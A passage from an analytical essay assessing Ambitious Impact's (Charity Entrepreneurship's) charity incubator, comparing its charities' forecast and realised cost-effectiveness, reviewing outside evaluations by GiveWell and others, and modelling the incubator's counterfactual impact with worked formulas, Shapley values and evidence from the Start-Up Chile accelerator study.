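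The most likely explanation is that someone replaced "cash" with "top GiveWell charities" by mistake. AIM does have a forecast in the higher range, since it expected the Institute for Development Innovation, which advises Indian states on welfare spending, to avert a DALY for under $4. But that charity was a few months old, and the post made its claim about "many" charities. Anyone who applied because of that sentence relied on a claim that was about ten times too strong.

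Newer results show that a charity can at first fall far short of its forecasts. In 2025, Ambitious Impact published updates written by some of its charities, including Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India through guided self-help on WhatsApp. In 2023, the Kaya Guides team thought the program could be 45 times as good as cash at improving people's wellbeing, and that helping one more person might eventually cost as little as $3.93. Two years later, it was spending about $140 per person and was 0.7 times as cost-effective as cash. (The update calls this "0.7× more cost-effective", but 0.7 times is less.) Kaya Guides planned to cut the cost to $25 per person and become about five times as cost-effective as cash by the end of 2026.

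Vida Plena, which runs group therapy in Ecuador, had expected to be at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers once it reached scale. Its 2025 estimate was $1,232 per DALY, worse than CE's figure for cash transfers. On a wellbeing measure, it is about 1.6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers if one uses Kaya Guides' benchmark.

Other charities reported better numbers. HealthLearn, which trains Nigerian health workers online in newborn care, estimated after a recent evaluation that it was 24 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Healthy Futures Global raised syphilis testing among pregnant women from 14% to over 96% in its pilot in the Philippines. It expected to avert a DALY for $140, which is about six times as cost-effective as cash transfers by CE's conversion. The results vary roughly as much as one would expect from a set of young charities, and they are much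 weaker overall than the headline multiples suggest. Even these figures may overstate how well the charities are doing overall, because only some of them contributed.

### Whether the measurement is circular

A forum user called Grayden made the most probing criticism of the 40/40/20 estimate in the discussion under Zarosa's post. Grayden argued that because CE founds charities to carry out ideas it already estimates to be highly effective, it will keep estimating that those charities are highly effective unless a team performs badly. In Grayden's view, a fair test would ignore the research behind the original decision and use only data that came in afterwards.

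Savoie accepted that this was a real concern for any organization that works through other charities. His preferred remedy was to rely on evaluators such as GiveWell and Founders Pledge, because they do their own research and have no reason to favour CE. If they regularly ranked CE's charities among the best in the world, the judgement would at least not be CE's own, though he admitted it would reflect any flaws in the evaluators' methods.

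Grayden replied that this solves only part of the problem. A charity can fail because the team does poor work, because the reasoning behind the idea is faulty, or because the underlying studies are misleading. An outside evaluator can check the reasoning, but will probably read the same studies. If studies with disappointing results are less likely to be seen, CE and the evaluator will both be too optimistic. AIM's way of choosing ideas makes this worse, because researchers who pick the best four of 240 ideas are likely to pick some whose estimates are too high by chance.

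Grayden also found 40% hard to believe and would have expected something closer to 5%. Savoie answered that few charities try purely to do the most good, so there are more easy wins than in business. He also set a lower bar for size, saying that CE would count a charity that spends $1 million a year and is twice as effective as GiveWell's best as a success, while Y Combinator would consider a company of that size negligible. He guessed that perhaps one in 25 CE charities had a significant chance of becoming really large. These are fair reasons to expect a higher success rate than start-ups have, but they don't justify a figure as high as 40%.

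Another reader, lilly, called the rates "implausibly good" because the charities were young and small, many charities achieve little and some do harm, and the three categories were vague. The post was also an advertisement, with applications due six days later. In particular, lilly suspected that many of the charities in the steady state belonged with the ones that might close. Later closures gave this some support. Two of the five charities from 2022, which CE's rule had placed in the steady state, closed within 15 months.

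### The Maternal Health Initiative

Kagel distinguishes idea failures, where the intervention is not cost-effective even when a team carries it out perfectly, from execution failures, where the idea is sound but the team gets poor results. Her example of an idea failure is the Maternal Health Initiative (MHI), which Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson founded after the 2022 programme. MHI trained health workers in northern Ghana to talk to new mothers about contraception at routine appointments.

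This Ambitious Impact charity's early figures looked excellent. In November 2023, it reported that one-to-one counselling had risen 4.3-fold at postnatal appointments and group talks eightfold at immunization sessions. It expected to avert a DALY for under $100, or for $34 if the government adopted the programme, according to a summary by the EA Forum Team.

The main pilot ran from September to December 2023 in six hospitals. It tested a conversation of about 20 minutes at appointments in the first six weeks after birth, and a group talk followed by a very short conversation at later immunization visits. The team copied each approach from a promising trial and hoped to raise contraceptive use by around ten percentage points. It surveyed 205 women before the training and 226 afterwards.

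Contraceptive use rose from 2% to 5% at postnatal appointments and fell from 15.2% to 14.2% at immunization visits, but neither change was statistically significant. A phone survey two weeks later found that use in the postnatal group had risen from zero to 22%, but the survey reached only 41 women after the training, and the founders doubted that it was reliable. They concluded that the immunization approach had not worked and that the postnatal one might have.

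The founders of MHI, an Ambitious Impact charity, closed it anyway because they no longer believed that more contraception soon after birth would prevent many pregnancies. Over 95% of the women in the postnatal group were abstaining from sex, and almost all were breastfeeding, which also makes pregnancy less likely. Surveys from 39 countries put the average length of this protection at more than 14 months. The founders explained in March 2024 that they could find only three studies of similar programmes that had measured pregnancies. Two found no effect, and the third found a 0.7% fall in pregnancies that came soon after a birth.

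MHI's theory of change was that counselling would increase contraceptive use, which would reduce unwanted pregnancies and so improve health. The trials had tested the first step, and most people in the field had taken the second for granted. International family planning bodies listed the approach as a proven practice. An outside evaluator who relied on the same trials could easily have approved the idea too, which is the danger Grayden had described.

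The founders still had money when they stopped. One of them wrote in Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning* that they were closing because the work was not valuable enough to justify its cost. They considered other projects in Ghana and other kinds of family planning, decided that existing organizations were better placed, and redirected their funding. Williamson joined AIM's senior staff the following month. Founders who can expect a good job afterwards have less reason to keep a weak charity going.

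Kagel says AIM is "happy" with this failure, which did produce a clear answer in under two years. But AIM could have had part of the answer sooner. One of the three studies came out in 2021, before AIM recommended the idea, although the pregnancy result took up only a single line. A researcher who had searched for effects on pregnancies might have found it before anyone travelled to Ghana.

Some closures are less informative. The Center for Effective Aid Policy, which lobbied European governments to spend aid more effectively, began with $160,000 in October 2022 and closed in May 2024. Its director could not say how much of the failure was due to the idea and how much to the execution. Healthier Hens spent almost $298,000 over three years, much of it looking for a way to reduce bone fractures in laying hens in Kenya. It judged its direct effect on hens to be somewhere between neutral and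 slightly positive, and never found an intervention it considered cost-effective. In August 2025, AIM was still looking for founders to tackle the same problem, this time by working with farm certification bodies in countries such as Germany and the UK.

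## What outside evaluators and funders have concluded

Apparently nobody outside AIM has evaluated the whole programme, which makes AIM's own figures matter more. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity and relies on other organizations to judge where it should go. Its page for donors, *AIM*, says that it knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has directly assessed the incubation programme. The page is fairly recent, because it uses the name that Coefficient Giving took in 2025, and no such evaluation seems to have appeared since.

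The closest thing to an outside evaluation of Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) programme is a method with no published results. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research nonprofit best known for randomized trials, developed a way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of very different charities. IPA's *Optimizing Cost-Effectiveness for Impact-Driven Charities* says CE wanted this partly to judge its programme as a whole. IPA revised the method while testing it on three charities, adding tools that show how much uncertain inputs affect a result and options for comparing charities across sectors. It also estimated what it would cost CE to keep using the method, and discussed with CE's leaders how to use it when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a one-year-old charity. CE paid for the work. IPA's account doesn't name the three charities or give an estimate for any of them.

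Outsiders have looked much more closely at individual charities, usually because they were deciding whether to fund them.

### Fortify Health

Fortify Health has the longest record of outside evaluation. It pays for and installs equipment that lets Indian mills add iron, folic acid and vitamin B12 to wheat flour, as GiveWell's *Fortify Health* explains. GiveWell recommended an $8.2 million grant in December 2021, when the charity worked with seven mills and reached about 350,000 people a year. Over the next three years it expanded to 125 mills that sell on the open market and produced more than 30 times as much flour, at about half the expected cost per person. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30*, recorded in May 2026, estimates that the grant was about twice as cost-effective as projected. GiveWell has renewed its support with $10 million over two years.

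Fortify Health, which Ambitious Impact counts among its charities, has published its own account of this result. It says its cost-effectiveness rose from 5 to 12 times that of cash, partly because of two revisions to GiveWell's model. GiveWell now includes two benefits that the 2021 projection left out, fewer newborn deaths and a greater capacity for physical work. It also uses data from IDinsight, a research organization, showing that people ate about 132 grams of the flour a day, rather than the 191 used in the earlier model. Each tonne of flour is therefore estimated to reach about 45% more people, each of whom gets less iron. Fortify Health attributes most of the improvement to better operations but gives no breakdown. Its explanation is plausible, since it cut the time needed to start work in a mill from 11 months to three, but part of the fall in cost per person presumably comes from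 the new flour figure.

The grant beat its forecast even though part of the plan failed. According to GiveWell (2022), the money was also meant to bring fortified flour into government programmes, starting with residential schools in Maharashtra. Officials there turned the project down in July 2024, after five years of talks. Fortify Health says three years of approaching senior officials led to only one pilot, which lasted a year. Officials wanted local evidence before they would allow a pilot, but the charity couldn't get that evidence without running one.

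What GiveWell confirmed is that Fortify Health can deliver iron cheaply to a lot of people. How much the iron improves their lives is still largely a modelling question, and GiveWell is funding a randomized trial in Bangladesh to find out how extra iron affects fatigue and other health outcomes. The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluated Fortify Health separately, rated the available evidence as weak. Its main doubt was whether reducing anaemia improves mental wellbeing at all. (The institute is itself on CE's list of charities.)

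### A charity dropped, and its successor funded

GiveWell's 2019 decision to stop supporting Charity Science Health is the clearest downgrade on record. GiveWell estimated that the charity's text-message reminders were about seven times as cost-effective as cash, but its top charities were around that level too and could still absorb large sums. A randomized trial would have cost roughly $1.6 million, not counting the cost of running the programme. The charity had also kept changing how it signed up parents, and had switched to sending surveyors door to door because only five hospitals had agreed to enrol patients. Its founders had also left to run CE, and GiveWell had made its earlier grants partly because it thought well of them.

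Charity Science Health wanted to work through state governments instead, and expected this to cost much less per child. GiveWell thought that might be right, but it sized its final grant to keep existing operations going and included no money for the new partnerships.

Four years later GiveWell gave $3.3 million to Suvita, the CE charity that had absorbed Charity Science Health. About $2 million was to expand reminders in Maharashtra from seven districts to all 36, using phone numbers from the state's database. GiveWell's *Suvita* (2024) estimates that the whole grant was 23 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

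For the Maharashtra part, GiveWell's calculation starts with about 5 million infants, at a cost of roughly 40 cents each. GiveWell assumed that reminders raise vaccination rates by two percentage points, which would prevent about 460 deaths before the age of five. Counting only those prevented deaths, GiveWell estimated that the work is about eight times as cost-effective as cash. It then added deaths prevented at later ages, higher adult incomes, and benefits from messages about breastfeeding. After some deductions, the estimate rose to 26 times as cost-effective as cash. More than two-thirds of that estimate therefore depends on benefits beyond early childhood survival, and GiveWell acknowledged that it had not thoroughly examined its assumption that vaccines keep protecting children after age five.

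GiveWell had even weaker evidence for the effect sizes. It took the two percentage points from its analysis of a similar programme in Pakistan. For Suvita's other programme, in which volunteers spread information about vaccination, it used seven points, Suvita's own rough estimate from a trial in the Indian state of Haryana that GiveWell had not yet reviewed in depth. Relying on the charity for this central number makes GiveWell's evaluation less of an independent check.

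GiveWell described this as its main reservation and forecast a 75% chance that further research would leave the grant above ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It later recorded that the forecast had come true and that Suvita had reached every district in Maharashtra. GiveWell's *Short Message Service (SMS) Reminders to Increase Infant Vaccination* puts a generic programme in Nigeria at roughly 12 times cash, which is well below 23, though for a different country.

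Mulago Foundation's *Suvita* lists $1 million in grants to the charity since 2021, which is useful support from a funder that isn't among AIM's principal donors. Giving What We Can no longer recommends Suvita, but the lost recommendation isn't new evidence about the charity, because Giving What We Can's *Childhood Immunisation Campaigns* attributes it to a change in which evaluators the organization relies on.

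### Ansh

GiveWell recommended a grant of nearly $2 million to Ansh in December 2024, when Ansh had been treating babies for less than a year. GiveWell's best guess in *Ansh* is that the grant is 13 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a plausible range of 6 to 19 times.

The grant would pay for kangaroo care for about 23,000 babies at $85 each. GiveWell guessed that 12% of such babies would die without the programme. Ansh's records showed about 6% dying in it, which would mean the programme prevents nearly half of the deaths. GiveWell didn't trust that comparison and assumed a 28% reduction in deaths instead. On that assumption, the grant would prevent an estimated 789 deaths, at a cost of about $2,500 each.

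The 12% figure is the weak point because nobody had good data on how many small babies died in these hospitals before Ansh arrived, and GiveWell did not expect the grant to provide any. GiveWell had planned to evaluate a similar kangaroo care programme run by r.i.c.e., the organization whose pilot AIM had mentioned in 2023. But India began requiring approval for a wider range of foreign-funded health research, and GiveWell's *r.i.c.e* reports that the two organizations suspended the evaluation in August 2024.

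GiveWell also did less desk research than it usually does for a grant of this size, partly because it had already studied kangaroo care. It sent a consultant to Rajasthan for three days and spoke to Ansh's chief executive three times. It made the grant partly to learn whether Ansh could grow without its quality declining, and it estimated a 50% chance that it would make another grant by December 2026.

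According to a footnote to the Ansh decision, GiveWell concluded in 2024 that cash transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously thought, but it kept the old value as its benchmark so that it could go on comparing programmes. Measured against the new estimate, Ansh is only about three or four times as cost-effective as cash. Suvita's multiple of 23 needs the same correction, and Fortify Health's 12 probably does too. Donors can still use the old multiples to rank charities, but those who read "13 times as good as cash" will overestimate the charity's advantage over cash.

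### Family Empowerment Media

Evaluators disagreed about Family Empowerment Media (FEM) from early on, and a later study has now gone against it. In May 2022 GiveWell estimated that family planning campaigns on the radio were 1.1 to 5.4 times as cost-effective as cash, depending on the country, and put the idea aside. FEM replied that it was much cheaper than the campaign GiveWell had studied. It put its own numbers into GiveWell's model, with a cost of $0.18 per woman reached instead of about $1, and got a result of about 27. Founders Pledge built a separate model and got about 22. (CE's summary attributes these two estimates the other way round.)

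Founders Pledge's *Family Empowerment Media* recommends the charity because maternal mortality in Nigeria is very high, contraceptives are free in many regions, and misconceptions keep women from using them. It also considers the evidence unusually strong for a mass media programme. Most of that evidence came from one randomized trial in Burkina Faso, where contraceptive use rose by 5.9 percentage points. The trial had only 16 clusters, and the result was barely statistically significant. A newer version, *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (2026), also reports that the campaign reduced births by 9%. This matters because the Maternal Health Initiative failed when its counselling did not seem to prevent pregnancies.

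An anonymous donor then commissioned a two-week review from Rethink Priorities. *Family Empowerment Media*, from February 2023, concluded with low certainty that the charity (FEM) was probably even more cost-effective than existing estimates suggested. It disclosed that the person overseeing the research had once worked at CE. The largest uncertainty was how long the effect would last. A family planning expert in Kano told the reviewers that women there who start using contraception rarely stop, but he also criticized FEM for leaving nothing behind that would let the state continue the work.

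The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Major Nigerian radio campaign failed to sustain rise in contraception uptake* (2026) describes the first long-term study of the Kano broadcasts. Arnold Okpani and colleagues used five years of clinic data to compare trends in Kano with those in neighbouring Jigawa, where the broadcasts were not available. The number of women starting contraception in Kano rose at first, then declined relative to Jigawa by 0.29 per 1,000 women each month. Attendance at counselling fell similarly. The researchers concluded that the campaign had not changed the long-term trend.

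One comparison state is weak evidence, and the expert in Kano had warned that the state's size makes it hard to compare with its neighbours. The number of new users can also fall while earlier users continue, because a campaign that quickly persuades most of the women open to persuasion leaves fewer to start later. Still, the new study's discouraging result is a better guide to what several years of broadcasting achieve than FEM's estimate of 27, which came from a three-month pilot and a simple before-and-after comparison.

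A randomized trial could settle more of this. In March 2023 GiveWell recommended $500,000 from an anonymous donor for the trial's equipment. According to GiveWell's *Family Empowerment Media*, FEM planned to randomly divide about 165 clinic areas into treatment and control groups. In the control areas, small transmitters with a range of a few kilometres would replace FEM's programmes with neutral content such as music. Researchers would survey women after 23 months and again a year later. FEM could not raise the rest of the money in time and moved the start from November 2023 to mid-2024, so the first results could not have come before mid-2026. In a recent update, FEM was still raising money to strengthen its evidence.

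### Shrimp and fish

Animal charities have their own evaluators, who work with less data. In November 2025 the Shrimp Welfare Project (2025) announced that Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended it for the third year running. Each recommendation lasts two years, so the three years reflect two evaluations. The reviewers in the latest one, Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project*, call the uncertainty of their cost estimates "very high" but think that both of the charity's programmes reach many animals very cheaply. They also examined the organization's health and its plans for spending extra money in 2026 and 2027, and found nothing that would have changed their decision.

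Animal Charity Evaluators once recommended another CE charity, the Fish Welfare Initiative, but its *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) doesn't list it. A charity needs a new evaluation to keep its place, so the absence alone doesn't show that anyone thinks less of the Fish Welfare Initiative.

### How independent the verdicts are

Some of the organizations that judge CE's charities also fund CE. In the year to March 2025, Charity Entrepreneurship received £1.95 million from Good Ventures, or 45% of its income. Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures on its giving, also funds charities that CE has incubated. Then called Open Philanthropy, it supplied the $8.2 million that GiveWell recommended for Fortify Health. Founders Pledge, which recommended FEM and praised Suvita, gave AIM £287,000 that year. Another £218,000 came through Giving What We Can, which had helped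 AIM run its programme for fundraising organizations.

Most of the favourable judgements come from a small group of organizations that know each other and largely agree on how to measure good. These ties don't make the verdicts wrong. A funder that puts millions into a charity has good reason to find out whether it works, and GiveWell, which isn't among AIM's principal donors, dropped Charity Science Health just as its founders were starting CE. Mulago's support for Suvita is some further evidence because Mulago is outside this group, though its page gives no estimate to compare with GiveWell's.

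Shared evidence, the problem Grayden raised, seems more serious than shared money. GiveWell was judging ideas from its own list when it assessed text-message reminders and iron fortification. When Ansh launched, it cited a 2016 Cochrane review (a systematic review of medical trials) for its claim that kangaroo care cuts deaths by a third, and GiveWell's work on kangaroo care also relies on a Cochrane review. CE took its effect size for FEM from the Burkina Faso trial, which GiveWell also used and Founders Pledge cited as a reason for its recommendation.

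Data collected after the charities had started are least open to this objection. Fortify Health's costs and IDinsight's consumption data are encouraging. Ansh's records are too, although they leave a large gap about baseline deaths. The clinic data from Kano are discouraging. This is little evidence for a programme that has launched more than 50 charities, and only the Kano study compared outcomes with those in a place the charity didn't reach.

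### From the best charities to the average one

AIM reported in its accounts for the year to March 2025 that nine of its charities, almost 20% of those it had launched, had received money from GiveWell. Five of them had received $7.5 million in new grants over about a year. Since GiveWell funds work on global health and poverty, the share must be higher among the charities it could have supported. This is a strong record with a demanding funder for such young organizations.

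The grants vary widely in size and purpose, though. Fortify Health's renewal was for $10 million. In February 2025 GiveWell gave Spiro $247,118 for work on tuberculosis in Pakistan, and that July it gave $81,000 to evaluate a pilot in Chad by Clear Solutions, which distributes treatments for diarrhoea. GiveWell's *Notify Health* describes a $160,000 bridge grant to keep a Nigerian version of Suvita's reminders going for six months while the charity tried to lower its costs. Some of these grants fund tests of whether an approach works, so a grant from GiveWell doesn't always mean that GiveWell thinks it does.

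A forum user called huw, choosing between AIM's programme for company founders and a job at Kaya Guides, estimated how much money a typical CE charity might raise. In a comment under *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, huw calculated that 30% of CE's charities had won money from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. These two funders supplied about two-thirds of all the money the charities raised, so huw multiplied their grants by 1.5 to allow for other donors. From the two funders' past grants, huw estimated lifetime funding at a median of $1.4 million and a mean of $20 million. Adjusting for the 30% chance of winning a grant from either funder reduced the median to about $500,000 and the mean to $6 million.

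The mean is so much higher because a few charities might one day raise hundreds of millions of dollars, as GiveWell's top charities do. CE's charities have raised far less so far. Fortify Health is one of the most successful on the list, and its two largest GiveWell grants total $18.2 million, which is only about the mean for charities that win a top funder. By August 2025, all the charities together had raised $68 million, or roughly $1.4 million each.

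Money raised is also a poor measure of good done. One reader told huw that $20 million from GiveWell would probably have done a lot of good elsewhere, and guessed that a dollar from other foundations or individuals might have 5 to 10 times the counterfactual impact of a GiveWell dollar. Huw agreed that the estimate did not adjust for this.

Multiplying the median by a 30% chance doesn't give the result for the charity in the middle, although the same calculation with a mean gives a sensible average. If 70% of CE's charities never win support from a top funder, the charity in the middle is one of them, and outsiders have published very little about such charities.

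## How much of the result the incubator caused

When GiveWell funds Ansh, donors learn much more about Ansh than about AIM. Ansh's founders might have started the same charity without the programme, and GiveWell might have given its $2 million to something that saved as many babies. For anyone thinking of copying CE, how much CE contributed matters even more than the charities' results, because a copy could at best reproduce the part that CE caused.

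### A formula for the difference AIM makes

The quantity to estimate is:

impact caused by AIM = sum over all its charities of [p × (V − F − D)] − C

V is the good a charity does, and p is the chance that the charity would not have existed without AIM. F is the good its founders would have done in other work, D is the good its donors' money would have done elsewhere, and C is AIM's own cost. V, F, D and C must all be measured in the same unit, such as dollars given to GiveWell's top charities.

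F and D are inside the brackets because founders who would have started the same charity anyway give up nothing by starting it through AIM. The formula can also cover charities that would have started later or been worse without AIM. If a charity runs for ten years, and without AIM would have started two years later and closed on the same date, AIM caused about a fifth of its work, so p is 0.2.

V should leave out anything that others would have done for the same people. Charity Entrepreneurship teaches founders that the other charities in a field are the biggest factor in their counterfactual impact. It compares giving chlorine to a Kenyan village that has dirty water with giving it to a Swedish city that already has clean water. Real cases are less clear. If r.i.c.e. or a state government would have brought kangaroo care to Ansh's hospitals two years later, Ansh's V includes only the babies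 it treats during those two years.

AIM's public evidence on p is mostly testimony. In *Introducing Charity Entrepreneurship*, Savoie accepted that some people would "undoubtedly" start charities without help, but thought many would not. On a recruitment page, Charity Entrepreneurship quotes founders of HealthLearn and Vida Plena, who both say their charities wouldn't exist without the programme. A recruitment page is unlikely to quote founders who think the programme made no difference.

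The value of p must also vary between charities. The Happier Lives Institute existed before it joined AIM's program, so AIM may have improved it but did not create it. Applicants who bring their own ideas are presumably more likely than others to start a charity without AIM.

For F, Kagel told Coefficient Giving that AIM considers what a charity's staff could otherwise be doing, and that its approach is "pretty conservative". Charity Entrepreneurship said it was stricter about counterfactuals than other organizations, but did not publish the deductions it makes. It intended its figure of $380,000 a year for the average co-founder to exclude what that person would have achieved in another high-impact job.

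That figure looks too high given the charities' budgets. At that rate, the 27 charities CE had at the time, with two founders each, would have produced a net gain worth about $20.5 million a year. They had raised about $25 million over four years, or roughly $6 million a year, so each dollar would have had to do more than three times as much good as a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities. A few policy charities might manage that, but it is a lot to expect on average across all 27, including the weak ones.

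D is probably much larger than C. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CHARITY ENTREPRENEURSHIP* shows that AIM spent about £8.3 million (roughly $10 million), including grants, in the three years to March 2025. Giving What We Can reports that the charities had raised over $68 million by 2025. If most of that money would otherwise have gone to equally good charities, most of the apparent benefit disappears.

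Charity Entrepreneurship has acknowledged this problem, writing that founders who hire and raise money only within effective altruism must compare their charity with wherever their staff and donors would otherwise have worked or given. It also saw an opportunity for a charity 1.5 times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation, a GiveWell favourite, to attract that organization's future donors and make their money go 50% further. But the new charity could claim credit for only the extra 50 cents of value per dollar.

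The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a nonprofit that could either win a $2 million grant that a similar organization would otherwise have won, or attract $1 million of new money to its cause. The new money does more good unless the nonprofit is at least twice as effective as its nearest rival.

A commenter on *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* suggested a way to deal with D. If the average CE charity uses a dollar about as well as the average GiveWell grantee, moving money from one to the other achieves nothing, so only money from other funders should count. Since huw estimated that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the charities' funding, this rule would reduce the $68 million to about $23 million. The rule gives too little credit to charities that are better than GiveWell's usual grantees, and too much if the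 remaining donors would also have given well.

Funders can estimate displacement more directly. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Influenced Giving Reports* covers $6.3 million that the evaluator gave to 207 projects between January 2019 and March 2025. It estimates that $3.8 million (60%) of it would not otherwise have gone to the neglected kinds of work the grants funded. AIM could ask its seed donors where their money would otherwise have gone and publish a similar figure.

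In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2025*, AIM estimates that one of its smaller programmes, a course for grantmakers, produced about $3 million of additional value through 14 people who together control about $40 million a year. It gives no such counterfactual estimate for the charities.

C is the easiest term to find, though the accounts need two adjustments. First, AIM's grants include money that seed donors gave for particular charities. Including that money in C would count it twice, because D already includes what those donors would otherwise have done with it. Second, the salaries in the accounts understate the value of what staff would otherwise have done. AIM pays most of them between £40,000 and £50,000. Savoie's alternative was to found another charity, and the £34,037 AIM paid him in his last full financial year as chief executive is a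 poor measure of what that charity might have achieved.

### Ten imaginary charities

Suppose an incubator launches ten charities. Two of them each do as much good as $30 million given to GiveWell's top charities. The other eight average $1 million, and some shut down. Donors put $10 million into each of the two successes and $500,000 into each of the others. That money would otherwise have gone to GiveWell's top charities. Each pair of founders would otherwise have done $1 million worth of good. The incubator itself costs $3 million. These numbers are invented, but the incubator's cost of $300,000 per charity is close to what AIM spends apart from grants.

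The ten charities do $68 million worth of good in total. If none would have existed without the incubator, each success adds $30 million − $1 million − $10 million = $19 million. Each of the others loses $500,000, because its founders and donors would have done slightly more good elsewhere. After the incubator's costs, the net gain is $31 million, less than half of the headline figure.

The next table shows the result in millions of dollars if some of the charities would have started anyway and done just as well.

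| Charities that would have started anyway | Neither success among them | One success among them | Both successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | – |
| Five | 33.5 | 14 | −5.5 |
| Eight | 35 | 15.5 | −4 |

If each charity is equally likely to be among those that would have started anyway, the average results for the three rows are $31 million, $14 million and $3.8 million. But the result depends far more on which charities would have started anyway than on how many. An incubator could be unnecessary for eight of its ten charities and still be an excellent investment if the other two are the successes.

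The value of the two successes matters just as much. If each did $15 million worth of good instead of $30 million, the gain in the first row would fall from $31 million to $1 million. Doubling the value of all eight other charities would raise the gain by only $8 million. The incubator's own costs hardly matter by comparison. If every charity had the same chance of starting anyway, the incubator would at least break even if that chance was about 91% or lower.

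A useful estimate for AIM would therefore focus on whether the founders of its few largest successes needed the programme. They may have needed it less than most, since people with the grit that AIM selects for may well start something regardless. On the other hand, according to the same recruitment page, about half of CE's most successful founders hadn't thought they should apply, and people with such doubts seem unlikely to have founded a charity alone. AIM wants at least one "unicorn", an exceptionally large and cost-effective charity, from every cohort, but Charity Entrepreneurship admits that it does "not yet fully understand the causal mechanisms" behind such successes.

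### Dividing the credit

Even if a charity would not have existed without AIM, it probably would not have existed without its founders or its first donors either. Savoie, writing as Joey (2018), raised this problem in *Triple counting impact in EA* (EA is effective altruism) before the programme began. He described a World Health Organization employee who found that separate teams' estimates of deaths from four diseases added up to more than all the deaths in a country. He argued that charities could make the same mistake. Fortify Health's founders, Charity Science and the early donors could each say that the charity would not have happened without them, and each claim credit for all of its impact.

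Readers replied that these claims can all be true. Each one compares the actual world with a world in which one party is missing. The differences need not add up to the total, so it is a mistake to add them. A donor who added the differences for Ansh could count the same babies four times, once each for the founders, AIM, the seed donors and GiveWell.

Adding up the impact each group claims can lead to bad funding decisions as well as inflated totals. One reader imagined that GiveWell spends $6 on research, another group spends $6 on publicizing it, and together they raise $10 for good charities. Neither can raise anything alone. A donor who assumes the research will happen anyway expects $6 of publicity to raise $10, and funds it. Another donor assumes the same about the publicity and funds the research, so the two donors spend $12 to raise $10.

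Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide a joint result into shares that add up to the whole. If the parties join one at a time, each adds some amount to the result when it joins. A party's share is the average of the amounts it adds across every possible joining order.

For example, suppose founders, donors and an incubator together produce a charity worth 12 units of good. Without the incubator, the founders and donors would have produced a smaller charity worth 6. No charity is produced unless both founders and donors take part. The three parties can join in six orders. The incubator adds 6 in the two orders in which it joins last and nothing in the other four, so its average contribution is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. The founders add 12 in the two orders in which they join last, and 6 in the one order in which they join after the donors but before the incubator.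 Their average is 30 ÷ 6 = 5, and the donors' average is the same.

| Party | Loss if this party is missing | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 12 | 5 |
| Donors | 12 | 5 |
| Incubator | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 12 |

The shares depend on who counts as a party. If the seed donors and the later funders count separately and all four parties are indispensable, then all 12 units depended on each party. Crediting each with the full 12 gives a total of 48, while the Shapley value gives each an equal share of 3.

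Shapley values are useful for a funder that supports AIM, its charities and their evaluators, and wants a total without double counting. They can mislead someone deciding what to do next. Suppose the incubator in the example costs 3 units. Its Shapley value of 2 makes it look like a waste, but if the founders and donors are going ahead anyway, adding the incubator produces 6 more units. The formula with p is the right one to use for that decision. In the research and publicity example, where neither side is committed, the donors should compare the full $12 with the full $10 before either pays.

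### What happens to start-ups just above the line

Company accelerators face the same difficulty, because they choose promising ventures and then report how well those ventures do. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) addresses it with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. Judges' scores are imprecise, so the two groups should be very similar except that more of the first group got in.

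They studied Start-Up Chile, which the Chilean government launched in 2010. It gives young companies about $40,000 each, without taking shares, and six months of shared office space. Outside judges rank the applications, and the programme usually admits about 100 companies per round. The researchers had records of 3,258 applicants from seven rounds, 616 of whom took part. Some winners declined and officials favoured very young companies, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points.

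The researchers found no evidence that the money and office space, on their own, affected companies' fundraising, size or survival. But the jump in participation was so small that a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

Two months into the programme, companies could compete for a place in a smaller scheme that the researchers call the entrepreneurship school. Each month, the winners had half-hour meetings with staff, other participants and industry experts to set goals and account for their progress. They also appeared at prominent events and on the programme's website. Judges scored each company's pitch, and staff usually rejected companies that scored below 3.6, though this was not a formal rule. Of the 276 companies that competed in four rounds, 59 got in. Reaching 3.6 raised a company's chance of admission by about 52 percentage points.

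The more conservative estimates are that, for companies near that line, the school raised the probability of getting further funding by 21%, tripled the average amount raised from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8. These estimates cover up to 4.75 years after the companies entered the programme.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee checked the comparison for several possible flaws. They found no sign that anyone had manipulated scores around either line. Companies above the 3.6 line were more likely to have raised money before, mostly from friends and family, but controlling for this did not change the results. Outcomes were hard to collect. Only 9% of applicants answered one survey, so the researchers also searched for the companies on Facebook, LinkedIn and a business database. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

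These results somewhat support the idea that AIM's training and mentoring matter as well as its money. But the school also gave companies a mark of approval, and the study can't separate the effect of that approval from the effect of what founders learned. AIM's name has a similar effect on some funders. If the name brings in money without making the charity better, other charities may lose what the AIM charity gains. Money raised was a main outcome in Chile, but in the formula for AIM it mostly increases D.

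When a programme has no usable admission cutoff, researchers can match each participant with a similar company that didn't take part. They can match on age, industry and earlier funding, but usually not on the founders' determination, which the selectors may have noticed. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee write that earlier studies generally had trouble separating accelerators' effects on ventures from the effects of selection. The studies they cite include work by Yu and by Smith and Hannigan, who argued that accelerators help start-ups succeed or fail sooner by revealing how good they are. This would benefit charities too, but it would make survival a poor measure of an incubator's success.

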